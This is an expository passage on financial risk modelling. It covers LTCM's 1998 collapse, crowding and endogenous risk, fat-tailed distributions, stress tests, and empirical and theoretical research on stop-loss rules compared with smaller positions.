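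The trouble had begun before Russia's default. On 7 July Salomon announced that it was closing its US arbitrage desk, which held many of the same trades as LTCM. It gave the job of selling them to another desk, which sold quickly because it wasn't accountable for the losses. After the default, investors everywhere rushed into safe assets that were easy to sell, a "flight to quality". LTCM had little money in Russia, but it typically owned the riskier or less liquid asset in each pair and had sold the safer one, so the rush hurt it. On 21 August alone it lost $550 million.

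At the end of August LTCM still seemed some way from bankruptcy. It had about $4 billion of working capital, including a credit line, and needed $2.1 billion of it to finance its positions. Its trading partners caused its collapse in September. Its contracts required LTCM to hand over collateral whenever prices moved against it. Hardly anyone was trading, so the banks on the other side could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and they had good reason to choose ones that made LTCM owe more. This cost the fund about $1 billion on its index options alone, nearly half of its September losses.

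### Underestimated risk or forced selling

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, concludes that LTCM severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. He also criticizes the fund for using the same estimated standard deviations and correlations both to choose its positions and to measure their risk.

Suppose ten trades all have a true sigma of 10%, and the estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 6.9%, so a fund that picks that trade and reports its estimate as the fund's risk will understate the risk by almost a third, even though the estimates are unbiased. Jorion adds that this procedure leads a fund towards trades that look like safe profits in recent data but amount to bets against extreme events, much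 like selling options.

MacKenzie puts more weight on other investors. LTCM's success had encouraged banks and hedge funds to copy it, until together they held what he calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. LTCM expected new buyers to limit the damage if a price gap widened. In August 1998, holders of these positions sold instead, because managers lost their nerve, hedge funds feared that their investors would withdraw money, and some bank desks hit their VaR limits. The sales widened the gaps further and caused more losses for everyone else with the same trades.

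He tests this by looking for cases where a flight to quality and forced selling by LTCM's imitators should have had different effects. A flight to quality should widen swap spreads in every country, whereas forced selling should widen them mainly where LTCM and its imitators had bet that spreads would narrow.

| Swap spread | LTCM's bet | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
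| Britain | Narrowing | 52 basis points | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Narrowing | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Widening | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The pattern fits forced selling. It is weaker in proportional terms, since the French spread rose by 35% and the American one by 56%, but the two countries where LTCM had bet on narrowing still saw the largest rises. Index options behaved similarly, with the sigma implied by five-year option prices rising by 7 to 10 percentage points on the five indices where LTCM had sold options, and by 4.7 points on Japan's Nikkei index, where it hadn't. MacKenzie has price data for nine of the 13 major positions. All nine are consistent with forced selling, and five are inconsistent with a flight to quality alone.

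A second comparison is September 2001, when the terrorist attacks in the United States also set off a flight to quality. By then, according to people MacKenzie interviewed, other firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades. LTCM's successor, JWM Partners, held a similar but smaller and less leveraged portfolio and roughly broke even that month.

This is good evidence, but it has limits. The price data come from JWM Partners, and many of the interviews are with LTCM's former partners, who look better if their imitators caused the crisis. Several things also differ at once in the 2001 comparison, including the fund's leverage.

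Jorion and MacKenzie can both be right, since Jorion explains why LTCM was exposed and MacKenzie explains why prices moved so far. Their explanations differ on whether a longer record would have helped. Adding older crises to the data would have given LTCM a better estimate of its risk if the problem was a short history, but would have helped much less if the problem was the superportfolio, because such a crowd of imitators had never existed before. The Working Group suggests a problem that anyone could have noticed by comparing LTCM's positions, without older data or knowledge of the imitators. LTCM had spread its money across countries and markets, but nearly everywhere it was betting that spreads would narrow.

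### Smooth records

Some strategies produce a steady record because they carry a risk of a rare, large loss. The economist Andrew Lo showed this in 2001 with an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners, which sold put options on the S&P 500. These options oblige the seller to compensate the buyer if the index falls below an agreed level. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, $100 million invested in the fund in 1992 would have grown every year and reached $2.7 billion by 1999, compared with $367 million in the index.

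A simpler example shows why such a record is such weak evidence. Suppose that each month a fund has a 99% chance of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its expected return is slightly below zero. Yet it has a 38% chance of getting through eight years without a loss, and the measured standard deviation of its monthly returns over those years would be zero. Nobody could detect the risk from those returns, but someone who read the fund's option contracts would see it at once. A model of the returns therefore omits a feature that is recorded in the fund's own books.

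Currency investors know a version of this as the "peso problem". In the early 1970s Mexico held its peso at a fixed rate to the dollar, and peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. Judged by the record, the extra interest looked like free money until Mexico devalued in 1976. Suppose peso deposits pay an extra four percentage points a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of a 40% devaluation. The extra interest then only offsets the expected loss. But there is a 35% chance that ten years will pass without a devaluation, and an economist who studies those years will find a profit that seems to have no explanation.

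The exchange-rate rule and the put options have the same effect on the data, but a currency investor has no contract that sets out the terms of a devaluation. The investor has to judge whether a government will keep its promise, and past exchange rates don't help when the rate has never moved.

People sometimes take such risks knowingly. In the experiment reported in *Fooled by Randomness? Financial Decision-Making under Model Uncertainty*, participants learned what the tail risk was and many still took it, so a better model would not have stopped them.

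### When the users of a model change the market

Sometimes the omitted feature is the use of the model. Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin called this "endogenous risk" in 2003, meaning risk that arises from the behaviour of people in the market rather than from events outside it. In *The myth of the riskometer*, Danielsson argues that a financial system changes as soon as people start using a new model of it, whereas nature generally doesn't react to an engineer's design.

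VaR limits are an example. Suppose a fund may hold any portfolio whose 99% one-day VaR is at most $2.33 million. With a daily sigma of 1%, it can hold $100 million. After a calm year sigma falls to 0.5%, and the fund can hold $200 million. If many funds do the same, their buying raises prices and the market looks safer still. Then a shock brings sigma back to 1%, and each fund has to sell half its portfolio. If those sales push sigma to 2%, each has to sell half of what is left. A model fitted to the calm year contains no sign of these forced sales, because the funds were buying then. Portfolio insurance, which called for selling as the market fell, worked similarly in the crash of October 1987.

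Accounts differ on how much VaR limits contributed to the 1998 turmoil. A trader told MacKenzie that accountants at some banks ordered desks to close positions once they hit their limits. Jorion has argued that the bank capital rules based on VaR react too slowly to market movements to have caused the turmoil, but this does not rule out an effect from desks' own daily limits. In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007), he describes the wider worry that banks with similar VaR systems will all trade in the same direction after a shock.

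Models can also become alike because people copy each other. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that less expert traders watched what Meriwether's group was buying. If their own model showed little value in a bond the group was buying, they adjusted it until it showed more. Firms that appeared to have valued a bond independently could then all be relying on one opinion. Daniel Beunza and David Stark argue in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance* (2009) that trading with models creates a systemic risk distinct from blind imitation or overconfidence.

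Omitting endogenous risk is harder to fix than an ordinary omission. If a modeller leaves out oil prices, adding them improves the model without changing the oil market. But if everyone adds a warning signal for forced selling, they may all sell when the signal appears.

### Testing the argument

LTCM's record included some turbulence, although modellers fit risk models mostly to ordinary times. The fund started during the 1994 bond market turmoil, which five years of data up to 1998 would have covered. Meriwether and his colleagues had also traded through the 1987 crash.

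Past returns can't reveal the omitted feature, as the argument assumes, but other data may. A futures exchange knows the size of each trader's position, and the Working Group found that some of LTCM's positions made up well over 10% of all outstanding contracts. Lenders know what haircuts they charge. LTCM also knew that other arbitrageurs held the same trades, which is one reason it expected correlations to be higher than the data showed. It made some allowance for crowding, but far too little. It is therefore hard to say whether crowding was an omitted feature or a badly estimated parameter.

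The events of 1998 show that such features can dominate returns in a crisis. Whether most very large losses therefore come from outside the model depends on the model. If one day in 1,000 is a crisis day for the $100 million portfolio, and forced selling on those days raises sigma from 1% to 4%, then a fall of 5% or more happens on a crisis day about once in 9,500 trading days on average. The table compares this with how often falls of the same size happen on ordinary days.

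| Distribution on ordinary days | Ordinary days produce such a fall | Share of such falls that come from crisis days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Once in 3.5 million days | 99.7% |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | Once in about 620 days | 6% |

The conclusion that omitted features cause most large losses is almost certainly right if the model uses a normal distribution, but wrong if it uses a Student t, because the model's own tail then produces falls of 5% far more often than crises do. The argument therefore works as a criticism of thin-tailed models but doesn't establish the conclusion in general.

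A defender could reply that the Student t has a fat tail only because modellers fitted it to records that already contain crises. That may well be true, in which case the fat tail reflects how often crises occur without identifying their cause. In the data used in GlobalCapital's *Taking the Tiger by the Tail*, the largest one-day fall of the dollar against the yen was 5.5%. A normal distribution implies such a fall once in 10 million years and extreme value theory implies one every 19 years, but neither figure contains information about who was selling or why.

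Hindsight is a more serious problem, because every model leaves out almost everything, and after any loss someone can find an omitted feature and call it the cause. In *Amaranth and the limits of mathematical modelling*, Kay cites an attempt to reconstruct the risk figures of Amaranth, a hedge fund that collapsed in 2006. The attempt suggested that the fund lost more than half its capital in a nine-sigma event in the energy markets. If the event took one day, the expected wait for it is about 35 quadrillion years under a normal distribution and 14 years under the Student t. Like LTCM's ten-sigma loss, this is evidence against the normal distribution, but the loss alone doesn't show whether the cause was an omitted feature, a fat tail or a rise in sigma.

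The famous cases are also a selected sample. People write books about LTCM because its story involves a hidden mechanism and two celebrated economists. Funds that borrowed too much and were wrong attract less theoretical interest. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the hedge fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 on highly leveraged investments in AI companies. With a leverage of three, a fall of about 22% in the holdings would produce a loss of that size. Such a fall over three months isn't very rare for a group of volatile shares, so a ruinous loss for a fund need not be a rare event in the market. Crowding may have made the fall worse, but the size of the loss isn't evidence that it did.

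The famous cases also leave out the times when a feature was present but no large loss followed. LTCM's trades, for example, were presumably already crowded for much of 1997. Estimating the danger of crowding would require counting the crowded trades that ended without a large loss, but people rarely write about those.

### Telling an omitted feature from a fat tail

The two explanations predict different things about a crisis, and some of these can be checked.

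Fat tails in individual markets don't explain why prices should move against one particular fund. On 2 September 1998, the day LTCM told its investors about its August losses, the price of hurricane bonds fell by 20%. These bonds lose money when hurricanes strike, and neither the chance of a hurricane nor the likely damage had changed, but LTCM owned some of them. This is about as clear an example as a market provides of a price falling because a troubled fund held the asset, although LTCM's holding was small.

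Nearly all of LTCM's positions lost money together. If each had only had a fat tail, or a higher sigma with the old correlation of 0.1, some would have gained in a month when others lost heavily. The shared losses point to a common cause, but a flight to quality would also be one, which is why MacKenzie's comparison between countries matters.

A later recovery in prices suggests that forced sales caused a loss. Such sales push prices away from what most investors think the assets are worth, so prices should come back once the selling ends. There is no reason to expect a loss caused by bad news about the asset to reverse. Royal Dutch's premium over Shell rose from 8% to more than 17% during the crisis and disappeared by the spring of 2001. But an investor who needs to decide in the middle of a crisis can't wait two and a half years for this evidence.

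If crowding or leverage causes large losses, they should be more common when crowding or leverage is high, whereas independent draws from a fixed fat-tailed distribution would produce them at random times. Warnings made in advance are therefore better evidence than explanations made afterwards. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund chief warns crowded equity dispersion trades risk sharp losses*, from November 2026, reports a warning that funds have crowded into a trade that could lose heavily if individual shares start moving together. The warning can turn out wrong because it specifies both the position and the trigger. One such warning proves little either way, and a fair test would assess all of them, including those that no losses followed.

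An investor deciding only how much capital to hold may not need to know what causes rare losses, since a fat-tailed distribution fitted to a long record may estimate their frequency tolerably well. The cause matters more once a loss has begun. If forced sales by other investors are pushing the price down, an investor who also sells may be giving up a position that would have recovered.

### What stress tests can do

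A stress test estimates what a portfolio would lose in a specified event, without assigning the event a probability. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, recommends putting more weight on such tests. He separates "known unknowns", such as model risk, liquidity risk and the risk that a trading partner fails, from "unknown unknowns", such as changes in regulation and market structure. He thinks some firms' risk models failed in the crisis because of known unknowns, and that models failed in 2008 largely because of unknown unknowns.

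The owner who put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million has $8 million of capital left if the portfolio falls by 12%, to $88 million. A simple test stops there, but a better one also includes a nervous lender, who now demands that capital make up at least 20% of the position, and a thin market, in which the owner can sell only at a 5% discount. The owner then has to sell holdings worth $64 million to meet the lender's demand, which costs another $3.2 million and leaves $24 million of holdings and $4.8 million of capital. This test needs no history of lenders behaving this way, which is its main advantage over a model fitted to past returns.

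But LTCM also ran stress tests for a huge stock market crash, an Italian default, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of European monetary union. It set money aside in case haircuts rose suddenly, and bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default. These scenarios were sensible, but the fund still came close to bankruptcy after a Russian default to which it had little direct exposure. Its staff had anticipated a flight to quality too, but they misjudged how other arbitrageurs would respond to one.

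One remedy is to test for large losses without specifying their cause. LTCM could have asked what would happen if every spread it was betting on widened at once, by several times the usual amount, while nobody was willing to buy. That test requires only a list of the fund's own positions, with no theory about Russia or imitators. But almost any leveraged portfolio fails if the imagined losses are large enough, and without a probability the test doesn't show which failures are worth spending money to avoid. The Working Group thinks managers should at least make that choice explicitly, because managers who leave extreme events out of their models are still deciding, by default, how much capital to hold against them.

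## Stop-loss rules when the behaviour of returns is known

Suppose the $100 million portfolio has just fallen 5%, and its owner knows how returns behave, including their average and how each day's return depends on earlier ones. The owner can then calculate whether selling now raises or lowers the expected return, even without knowing what caused the fall.

### The stopping premium

Kaminski and Lo study a rule with three settings, which are a window of one or more periods, an exit threshold and a re-entry threshold. The investor sells everything and moves into a safe asset when the portfolio's returns over the window add up to a loss greater than the exit threshold. The investor buys back after the first period in which the portfolio would have earned at least the re-entry threshold. With a window of 20 days, an exit threshold of 5% and a re-entry threshold of 1%, the investor sells once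 the last 20 daily returns add up to a loss of more than 5%, and buys back after the first day on which the portfolio would have gained at least 1%.

Kaminski and Lo chose different tests for selling and buying back to counter two common investor habits. Investors tend to take more risk as their losses mount, and a fixed exit threshold prevents this. They are also slow to return to a strategy that has lost them money, so the re-entry test depends only on the latest return.

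The stopping premium is the strategy's expected return with the rule minus its expected return without it. The two can differ only while the investor is out, so

stopping premium = p × (r_f − E[r | out])

Here p is the fraction of time the investor is out of the strategy, r_f is the risk-free rate, and E[r | out] is the strategy's expected return during that time. The rule raises the investor's expected return only if E[r | out] is below r_f. The formula excludes the loss that triggered the sale because the investor suffers it with or without the rule.

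### Independent returns

If returns are independent, past losses contain no information about future returns. The strategy's expected return is then the same while the investor is out as at any other time. Call it μ. The formula becomes

stopping premium = −p × (μ − r_f)

This is negative whenever μ is above the risk-free rate. If the strategy is expected to earn 5% a year more than the safe asset, and the owner holds the safe asset instead 20% of the time, the rule costs 1% a year, or $1 million on the $100 million portfolio. Changing the window or the thresholds affects this cost only by changing how much time the owner spends out of the strategy.

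The result also holds when returns aren't normally distributed. If daily returns are independent and follow a fat-tailed Student t distribution, five-sigma falls are thousands of times more common than under a normal distribution, but a fall today still doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. A fat tail is therefore a reason to hold a smaller position from the start, not to sell after a loss. The result requires the investor to know μ, because otherwise a loss may be evidence that μ is lower than the investor thought.

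### Momentum and mean reversion

The simplest way to let returns depend on the past is to let each one depend on the one before:

r_t = μ + ρ(r_(t−1) − μ) + ε_t

where ε_t is random noise. If ρ is positive, a poor return tends to precede another poor one, which is momentum. If ρ is negative, returns tend to bounce back, which is mean reversion.

The return that triggers a sale is usually a bad one, roughly one sigma below the average. The expected return for the next period is therefore about μ − ρσ. Being out for that period pays if μ − ρσ is below the risk-free rate, which gives Kaminski and Lo's condition:

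ρ ≥ (μ − r_f) / σ

The right-hand side is the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by sigma. It must be measured over the same period as ρ. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to a monthly ratio of only 0.29, which a monthly ρ can match even though ρ must be below 1. For the owner's portfolio, a 5% annual premium is 0.02% a day and daily sigma is 1%, so a daily ρ of 0.02 is enough.

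With mean reversion, the rule does more damage than when returns are independent, because it sells the portfolio when its expected return is above average. If ρ is −0.05, the portfolio's expected return above the risk-free rate is 0.07% on the day after a typical trigger, compared with 0.02% on an average day.

Jeon and Masturzo (2025), in *Stop the Losses!*, checked this condition with 900 simulated strategies, 100 for each of nine values of ρ between −0.075 and 0.125. Each strategy ran for 25 years with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.025, a stop at a 5% loss and re-entry after a 0.5% gain. On average, the stop barely changed returns when ρ was 0.025, lowered them when ρ was smaller and raised them when ρ was larger, as Kaminski and Lo's condition implies.

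### Switching regimes

Investors often defend stops as protection against a change in market conditions rather than as a bet that yesterday's return will repeat. Kaminski and Lo represent this with a market that switches between two regimes. Returns are independent within each regime, with a high average μ₁ in the good one and a low average μ₂ in the bad one. Let q be the share of the investor's time out that falls in the bad regime. The stopping premium is positive if

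q ≥ (μ₁ − r_f) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

If the bad regime still earns more than the safe asset, the right-hand side is above 1 and no stop can help, however well it detects the change. The worse the bad regime, the less accurate the stop has to be. Kaminski and Lo suggest this may explain why stops appeal to investors who are very pessimistic about bad markets.

Kaminski and Lo fitted this model to US stock index futures. The average return was 22.3% a year in the good regime and −39.0% in the bad one. If the safe asset earns 1.2%, the stop breaks even when q, the share of time out of the market that falls in the bad regime, is about 34%. Leaving the market at random would give a q of about 24%, because the bad regime must occur that often for the overall average return to match the 7.3% in the data. The stop therefore has to be only moderately better than chance. If q were 50% and the investor were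 out of the market 20% of the time, the stop would add about 1.9% a year. However, Kaminski and Lo estimated the two regime averages with hindsight, and an investor at the start of the period couldn't have known them.

### Stock and bond futures, 1993 to 2011

Kaminski and Lo then tested the rule on daily prices of S&P 500 futures from 5 January 1993 to 7 November 2011. When the rule triggered a sale, they moved the money into futures on ten-year US Treasury notes.

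| | Stock futures | Treasury futures |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Annual volatility (sigma) | 19.5% | 6.3% |
| Worst day | −9.9% | −2.4% |

The tests used windows from three days to more than two years, exit thresholds between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and re-entry returns measured over a day, a week, a month or a quarter. Most short-term rules lowered returns, while rules that worked in months or quarters did better and sometimes raised them. One monthly version raised the annual return by 1.5 percentage points and cut volatility by 5 points, which increased the Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to nearly 0.6. The exit threshold mattered more than the re-entry threshold.

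The failure of the short-term rules fits the formula for momentum. In Kaminski and Lo's summary statistics, the daily ρ of stock futures is −0.06, although their text describes it as positive. With a daily sigma of about 1.2%, each day out of the market immediately after a trigger would cost roughly 0.1%. The gains from the longer-term rules fit the two-regime model better, because a slow rule has time to react when a market stays bad for months.

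This is evidence that a stop can raise returns, but it comes from a single market that had two long declines, in 2000–02 and 2007–09. The highest figures come from the best of many settings, and the test ignores trading costs. Part of the gain may have come from the bonds, which tended to rise when stocks fell. Kaminski and Lo suggest that a flight to safety after stock losses may create momentum in both markets. At the time, Kaminski worked at Alpha K Capital, and Lo, a professor at MIT, was also chief investment strategist at the investment firm AlphaSimplex.

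### Individual stocks and trading costs

*Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs* (Lo and Remorov, 2017) derives formulas that include trading costs. *Dynamic trading and behavioral finance* (Remorov, 2016), a thesis that Lo supervised, reports results for a large sample of individual US stocks. Tight stops tended to do worse than holding the stock because they caused too much trading, but stops could beat holding for stocks with enough momentum. Some versions slightly reduced the risk of large losses.

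If a tight stop triggers ten times a year and each trade costs 0.2% of the position, the ten sales and ten repurchases cost 4% a year. That is four times the 1% the owner loses by missing the 5% premium for a fifth of the year.

Other research on US stocks found a larger reduction in risk. Dai (2021) compared stops with a portfolio chosen for the best balance of average return and variance. The stops earned less on average but reduced both overall and downside risk, especially in falling markets. ACFR reports similar results for trailing stops, which had lower Sharpe ratios than their benchmark but reduced downside risk, most of all for volatile stocks and stocks that were easy to trade.

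### What a stop-loss strategy wastes

The stopping premium measures only expected return, although an investor who is out of the market also takes less risk. *Inefficient Dynamic Portfolio Strategies or How to Throw Away a Million Dollars* (Dybvig, 1988) accounts for this by comparing a strategy's cost with the lowest price at which an investor could get the same final amounts with the same probabilities. The difference is waste for anyone who cares only about those amounts and their probabilities, however much they dislike risk.

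Suppose interest rates are zero and a share starts at $100, then moves four times, each time rising $12 or falling $8 with equal probability. An investor holds the share with a stop at $92. If the share falls once and then rises three times, it ends at $128, but the investor sold after the fall and has $92. If the share rises twice and then falls twice, it ends at $108, and the investor, who never sold, has $108. Each of these paths has a probability of 1 in 16.

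Most people value a dollar more when the market has done badly, so a contract that pays out on a worse path costs more. With these share prices, a contract paying $1 on the path to $128 costs 3.84 cents, while one paying $1 on the path to $108 costs 5.76 cents. The investor could therefore save 31 cents by arranging to receive $108 on the path to $128 and $92 on the path to $108, without changing the chances of ending up with each amount. Making every such exchange would save 48 cents per $100.

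*Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) explains that, in general, the cheapest way to obtain a given set of payoffs and probabilities is with a payoff that rises with the asset's final price. A stop-loss rule's payoff depends on the path the price took, so it can be lower when the final price is higher. *Efficient Trading Strategies in the Presence of Market Frictions* (Jouini and Kallal, 2001) reports Dybvig's finding that typical stop-loss strategies waste about 0.5% a year under reasonable assumptions.

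Jouini and Kallal show that this waste can disappear when borrowing is expensive. They consider an investor who borrows to buy an asset with a sigma of 20% and an expected return 10 percentage points above the riskless rate. The investor sells if unexpected losses reach 10% of the initial investment. Over one year, this rule wastes 0.79% if the investor can borrow at the riskless rate and 0.49% if borrowing costs 3 points more. It wastes nothing if borrowing costs 10 points more, because interest then uses up the whole expected gain from the borrowed money.

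### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Jeon and Masturzo work for Research Affiliates, which sells advice on strategies like the ones they tested. They are interested in stops partly because of March 2020, when an index of funds that follow such strategies fell by more than 10%. The index's volatility over the previous year had been 4.4%, so the fall was an eight-sigma monthly loss.

They tested two strategies on 25 years of data from 71 futures and currency contracts. One strategy combined 12 sub-portfolios, each following a single signal, such as how cheap an asset looked, in shares, bonds, commodities or currencies. They set stops at losses of 0.1 to 0.5 times a sub-portfolio's volatility, and sold either all or half of it when a stop was triggered. For a sub-portfolio with volatility of 10% a year, the tightest stop triggers after a fall of about 1%, which can happen on one bad day.

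No stop-loss setting improved the strategy's return or its Sharpe ratio, which was 0.93 without stops. When the tightest stops sold the whole position, trading costs made the Sharpe ratio negative. Stops set at 0.3 times volatility or wider reduced performance only slightly, and by less when they sold only half the position. Every setting made returns less skewed towards large losses, and the wider stops in particular reduced the maximum drawdown.

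The other strategy followed trends, buying contracts that had risen over the past year and betting against those that had fallen, with stops applied to each contract. Selling half at 0.2 times volatility cost little, but the effect on the maximum drawdown was less reliable. Stops helped both strategies in March 2020. In April 2025, when US tariff announcements shook markets, they helped the 12-part strategy but not the trend-following one, which missed much of the rebound. Jeon and Masturzo write that their results allow for trading costs and next-day trading, although the article's standard disclaimer says it makes no allowance for trading costs.

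Varma is more critical in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, an essay summarising Varma's paper in the November 2025 *Journal of Portfolio Management*. The paper, *The False Promise of Drawdown Rules*, used nearly three decades of data on dozens of exchange-traded funds. It found that fixed drawdown rules rarely helped, because investors often sold before a recovery and bought back before the next fall. For example, an investor might sell after a 10% fall, buy back once the price has fully recovered, and sell again after an 11% fall. The investor has then lost about 20%, although the fund is only 11% below where it started.

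Drawdown rules also seemed to help pair trades, in which an investor buys one fund and bets against another. But most of those pairs earned little over their full history, so any rule that closed them reduced losses. When Varma looked only at periods when there was a reason to hold the pair, most of the benefit disappeared.

Varma also criticises a common measure that divides return by drawdown. If two funds each lose 10%, one with a drawdown of 10% and the other with a drawdown of 20%, they score −1 and −0.5, so the fund with the deeper drawdown looks better. Varma's version multiplies return by drawdown when the return is negative. The scores become −0.01 and −0.02, and the fund with the deeper drawdown ranks lower. Investors who use the common measure to judge stop-loss rules could reach the wrong conclusion in losing periods.

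Varma runs an investment firm, VS Asset Management, and recommends judging each drawdown in context instead of using a fixed limit. In this approach, a fall in one position may be an opportunity, while simultaneous falls in many assets call for action. An investment manager has a commercial interest in favouring judgement over simple rules. The essay also doesn't estimate the average cost of drawdown rules, so it's hard to compare with the other studies.

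In *Why Tight Stop-Losses Often Hurt Investors* (CFA Institute, 2026), Xinyu Xiong, a risk specialist at Citi, tested stops of different widths by simulating 500 investors who entered the S&P 500 at random dates between 2000 and 2005. They bought when the index rose above its moving average and sold at a stop or at a profit target of 15–30%. Wider stops increased the share of trades that made money but also made the average loss larger relative to the average gain. Returns fell sharply when stops were tighter than the best level and only gradually when they were wider, so an investor who doesn't know the best level should prefer a stop that is too wide to one that is too tight.

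### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers applied stops to different investments. Kaminski and Lo used a stock index during a period with two long declines, which gave a slow rule time to work. Jeon and Masturzo's 12 sub-portfolios balanced purchases against bets on falling prices, so a long market decline did not necessarily mean a long run of losses. The sub-portfolios that bought cheap assets may have had better prospects after a loss. Varma's funds covered many markets, and rules that seem to suit the S&P 500 did not suit funds that track British or Japanese shares.

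The period over which a stop-loss rule measures losses matters because the same asset can behave differently over different periods. In Kaminski and Lo's data, daily stock returns tended to reverse slightly, while bad markets could last for months. A stop triggered by a three-day loss therefore relies on a different pattern from one triggered by a six-month loss.

The re-entry rule determines how much of a rebound the investor misses. An investor who waits for the price to return to its old level always buys back higher than they sold. Someone who buys after one good day misses less but may have to sell again soon. Jeon and Masturzo used three-day returns, so their investor could miss the start of a sharp recovery such as the one in April 2025.

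Remorov found that trading costs matter most for tight stops. Kaminski and Lo ignored these costs, which should have helped their short-term rules most, but those rules still did badly. The gains they found came from slower rules, which trade less often, so including costs would probably reduce those gains without eliminating them.

### A lower price as a reason to buy

A value investor buys an asset when its price is below their estimate of its value. To such an investor, a stop-loss rule seems to sell at the wrong time, because a lower price makes the asset a better purchase if its value hasn't changed. Suppose a share is worth $25 and the investor buys it at $20, expecting a gain of 25%. If the price falls to $16 while the value stays at $25, the expected gain rises to 56%. A stop at a 10% loss would have sold the share at $18, when the expected gain was 39%.

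This objection is correct if the value hasn't changed. In Kaminski and Lo's terms, this is mean reversion, where a stop does the most harm. Many professionals seem to share this view. In a survey that Remorov reports, most institutional investors expected to adjust their shareholdings strongly against recent returns, while individual investors on average expected to follow recent returns.

Large falls are also common among shares that later do well. Morgan Stanley (2025) examined the shares of more than 6,500 companies from 1985 to 2024 and pointed out that even an investor with perfect foresight about long-term returns would have had painful drawdowns. An investor using a tight stop would have sold some of the best investments. But Morgan Stanley also warns that a rebound from a low doesn't make a share a great investment.

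Rules that buy after a fall do the opposite of stop-loss rules, which sell after one. AQR's *Hold the Dip* (2025) tested 196 such buying rules on the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2025. The investment firm Alpha Architect explains that buying the dip works well when declines are brief and badly when they are the start of a long drawdown. AQR is an asset manager too, so it also has a commercial interest in its research.

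Holding on may be harder than recent history suggests. In a 2009 BBC interview, the investor Charlie Munger said that shareholders must be prepared for very large falls. Alpha Architect notes that the US market more than tripled between then and August 2025, with only two fairly short declines. That period was unusually favourable to investors who held on because it began a few months after the low of the financial crisis.

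The objection also assumes that the investor can wait. Royal Dutch's premium over Shell eventually disappeared, as LTCM had expected, but the fund had run out of capital long before then. A value investor who borrows may have to sell at the lowest price even if the estimate of value was right. In most cases the investor doesn't know that the value is unchanged, because the fall in price may be evidence that the estimate was wrong.

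### Stops compared with smaller positions

Most of these studies credit stops with reducing risk, but an investor can also reduce risk by always holding a smaller position. *Drawdowns* (van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) notes that drawdown rules change both risk and expected return, so a fair test compares a stop with a smaller position that carries the same risk.

For independent returns, Kaminski and Lo's formula for the change in variance is

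change in variance = −pσ² + p(1 − p)(μ − r_f)²

With daily returns, the last term is tiny, so a stop multiplies sigma by about √(1 − p). An owner who is out of the asset 20% of the time lowers annual sigma from 15.8% to 14.1%. Holding a constant position of 89% of the original size would also lower sigma to 14.1%. The table compares the two, assuming an expected return of 5% a year above the safe asset.

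| Time out | Annual sigma | Cost of the stop | Constant position with the same sigma | Cost of that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.4% | 0.25% a year | 97% | 0.13% a year |
| 10% | 15.0% | 0.50% | 95% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 14.1% | 1.00% | 89% | 0.53% |
| 40% | 12.2% | 2.00% | 77% | 1.13% |

Even before trading costs, the stop gives up nearly twice as much of the premium as a smaller constant position with the same volatility. An owner who holds the full position 80% of the time earns 80% of the premium. Because variance depends on the square of the position, an owner who always holds 89% of the full position has the same variance but earns 89% of the premium.

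When returns aren't independent, a stop-loss rule can earn more than a smaller position with the same volatility. Kaminski and Lo's monthly rule reduced volatility from 19.5% to about 14.5% and earned about 8.8% a year. Holding 74% of the original position in stock futures would have produced the same volatility but earned only about 5.4%. The rule's advantage may have been luck.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found the opposite in trading programs that use a language model to choose stocks. It compared four risk rules, including an 8% stop-loss, with two requirements to keep a fixed share of the money in cash. The table shows the change in return in percentage points.

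| | Falling market of 2022 | Rebound of 2020 | All three test periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four risk rules | +12.6 | −25.5 | −7.5 |
| One cash requirement | +11.9 | −21.4 | −4.2 |
| The other cash requirement | +24.3 | −24.8 | +0.1 |

The rules worked mainly by keeping the programs out of stocks, which a cash requirement does more simply. On its own, the stop-loss lowered the share of money in stocks by 10.4 points and reduced the worst five-day loss by 2.3 points. It also changed which stocks the programs held, which cost 5.8 points.

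Risk depends on the shape of the distribution of returns as well as its volatility. Halving a position halves every gain and loss, so it leaves the skewness unchanged. A stop can change the shape, as it did in all of Jeon and Masturzo's tests of the 12-part strategy. An investor who particularly wants to avoid large losses might accept a lower return in exchange, although Dybvig's result implies that options could in principle provide the same distribution of final wealth more cheaply.

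A well-timed reduction may also limit the deepest drawdown. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) tested a rule that cut leverage when returns had recently fallen outside the model's predicted range too often. Like a stop-loss rule, it reduces a position after bad surprises. The signal peaked after a shock, when prices were already recovering, so the rule sold near the bottom in late 2018 and early 2020 and did not raise growth. But a version that reacted to downside surprises had a maximum drawdown of 20.3%, lower than with any of 40 placebo signals, whose median was 27.7%. Typical drawdowns did not improve. An investor with a leverage of four loses all their capital after a 25% fall, so they would survive a 20.3% drawdown but not a 27.7% one.

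## Stop-loss rules when the strategy itself may be wrong

Few investors know their strategy's true average return. If volatility is 10% a year, 25 years of returns still leave a standard error of two percentage points in the estimated annual average, so a strategy that earns nothing could easily appear to earn 2% a year. A loss may then be evidence that the strategy never worked or has stopped working.

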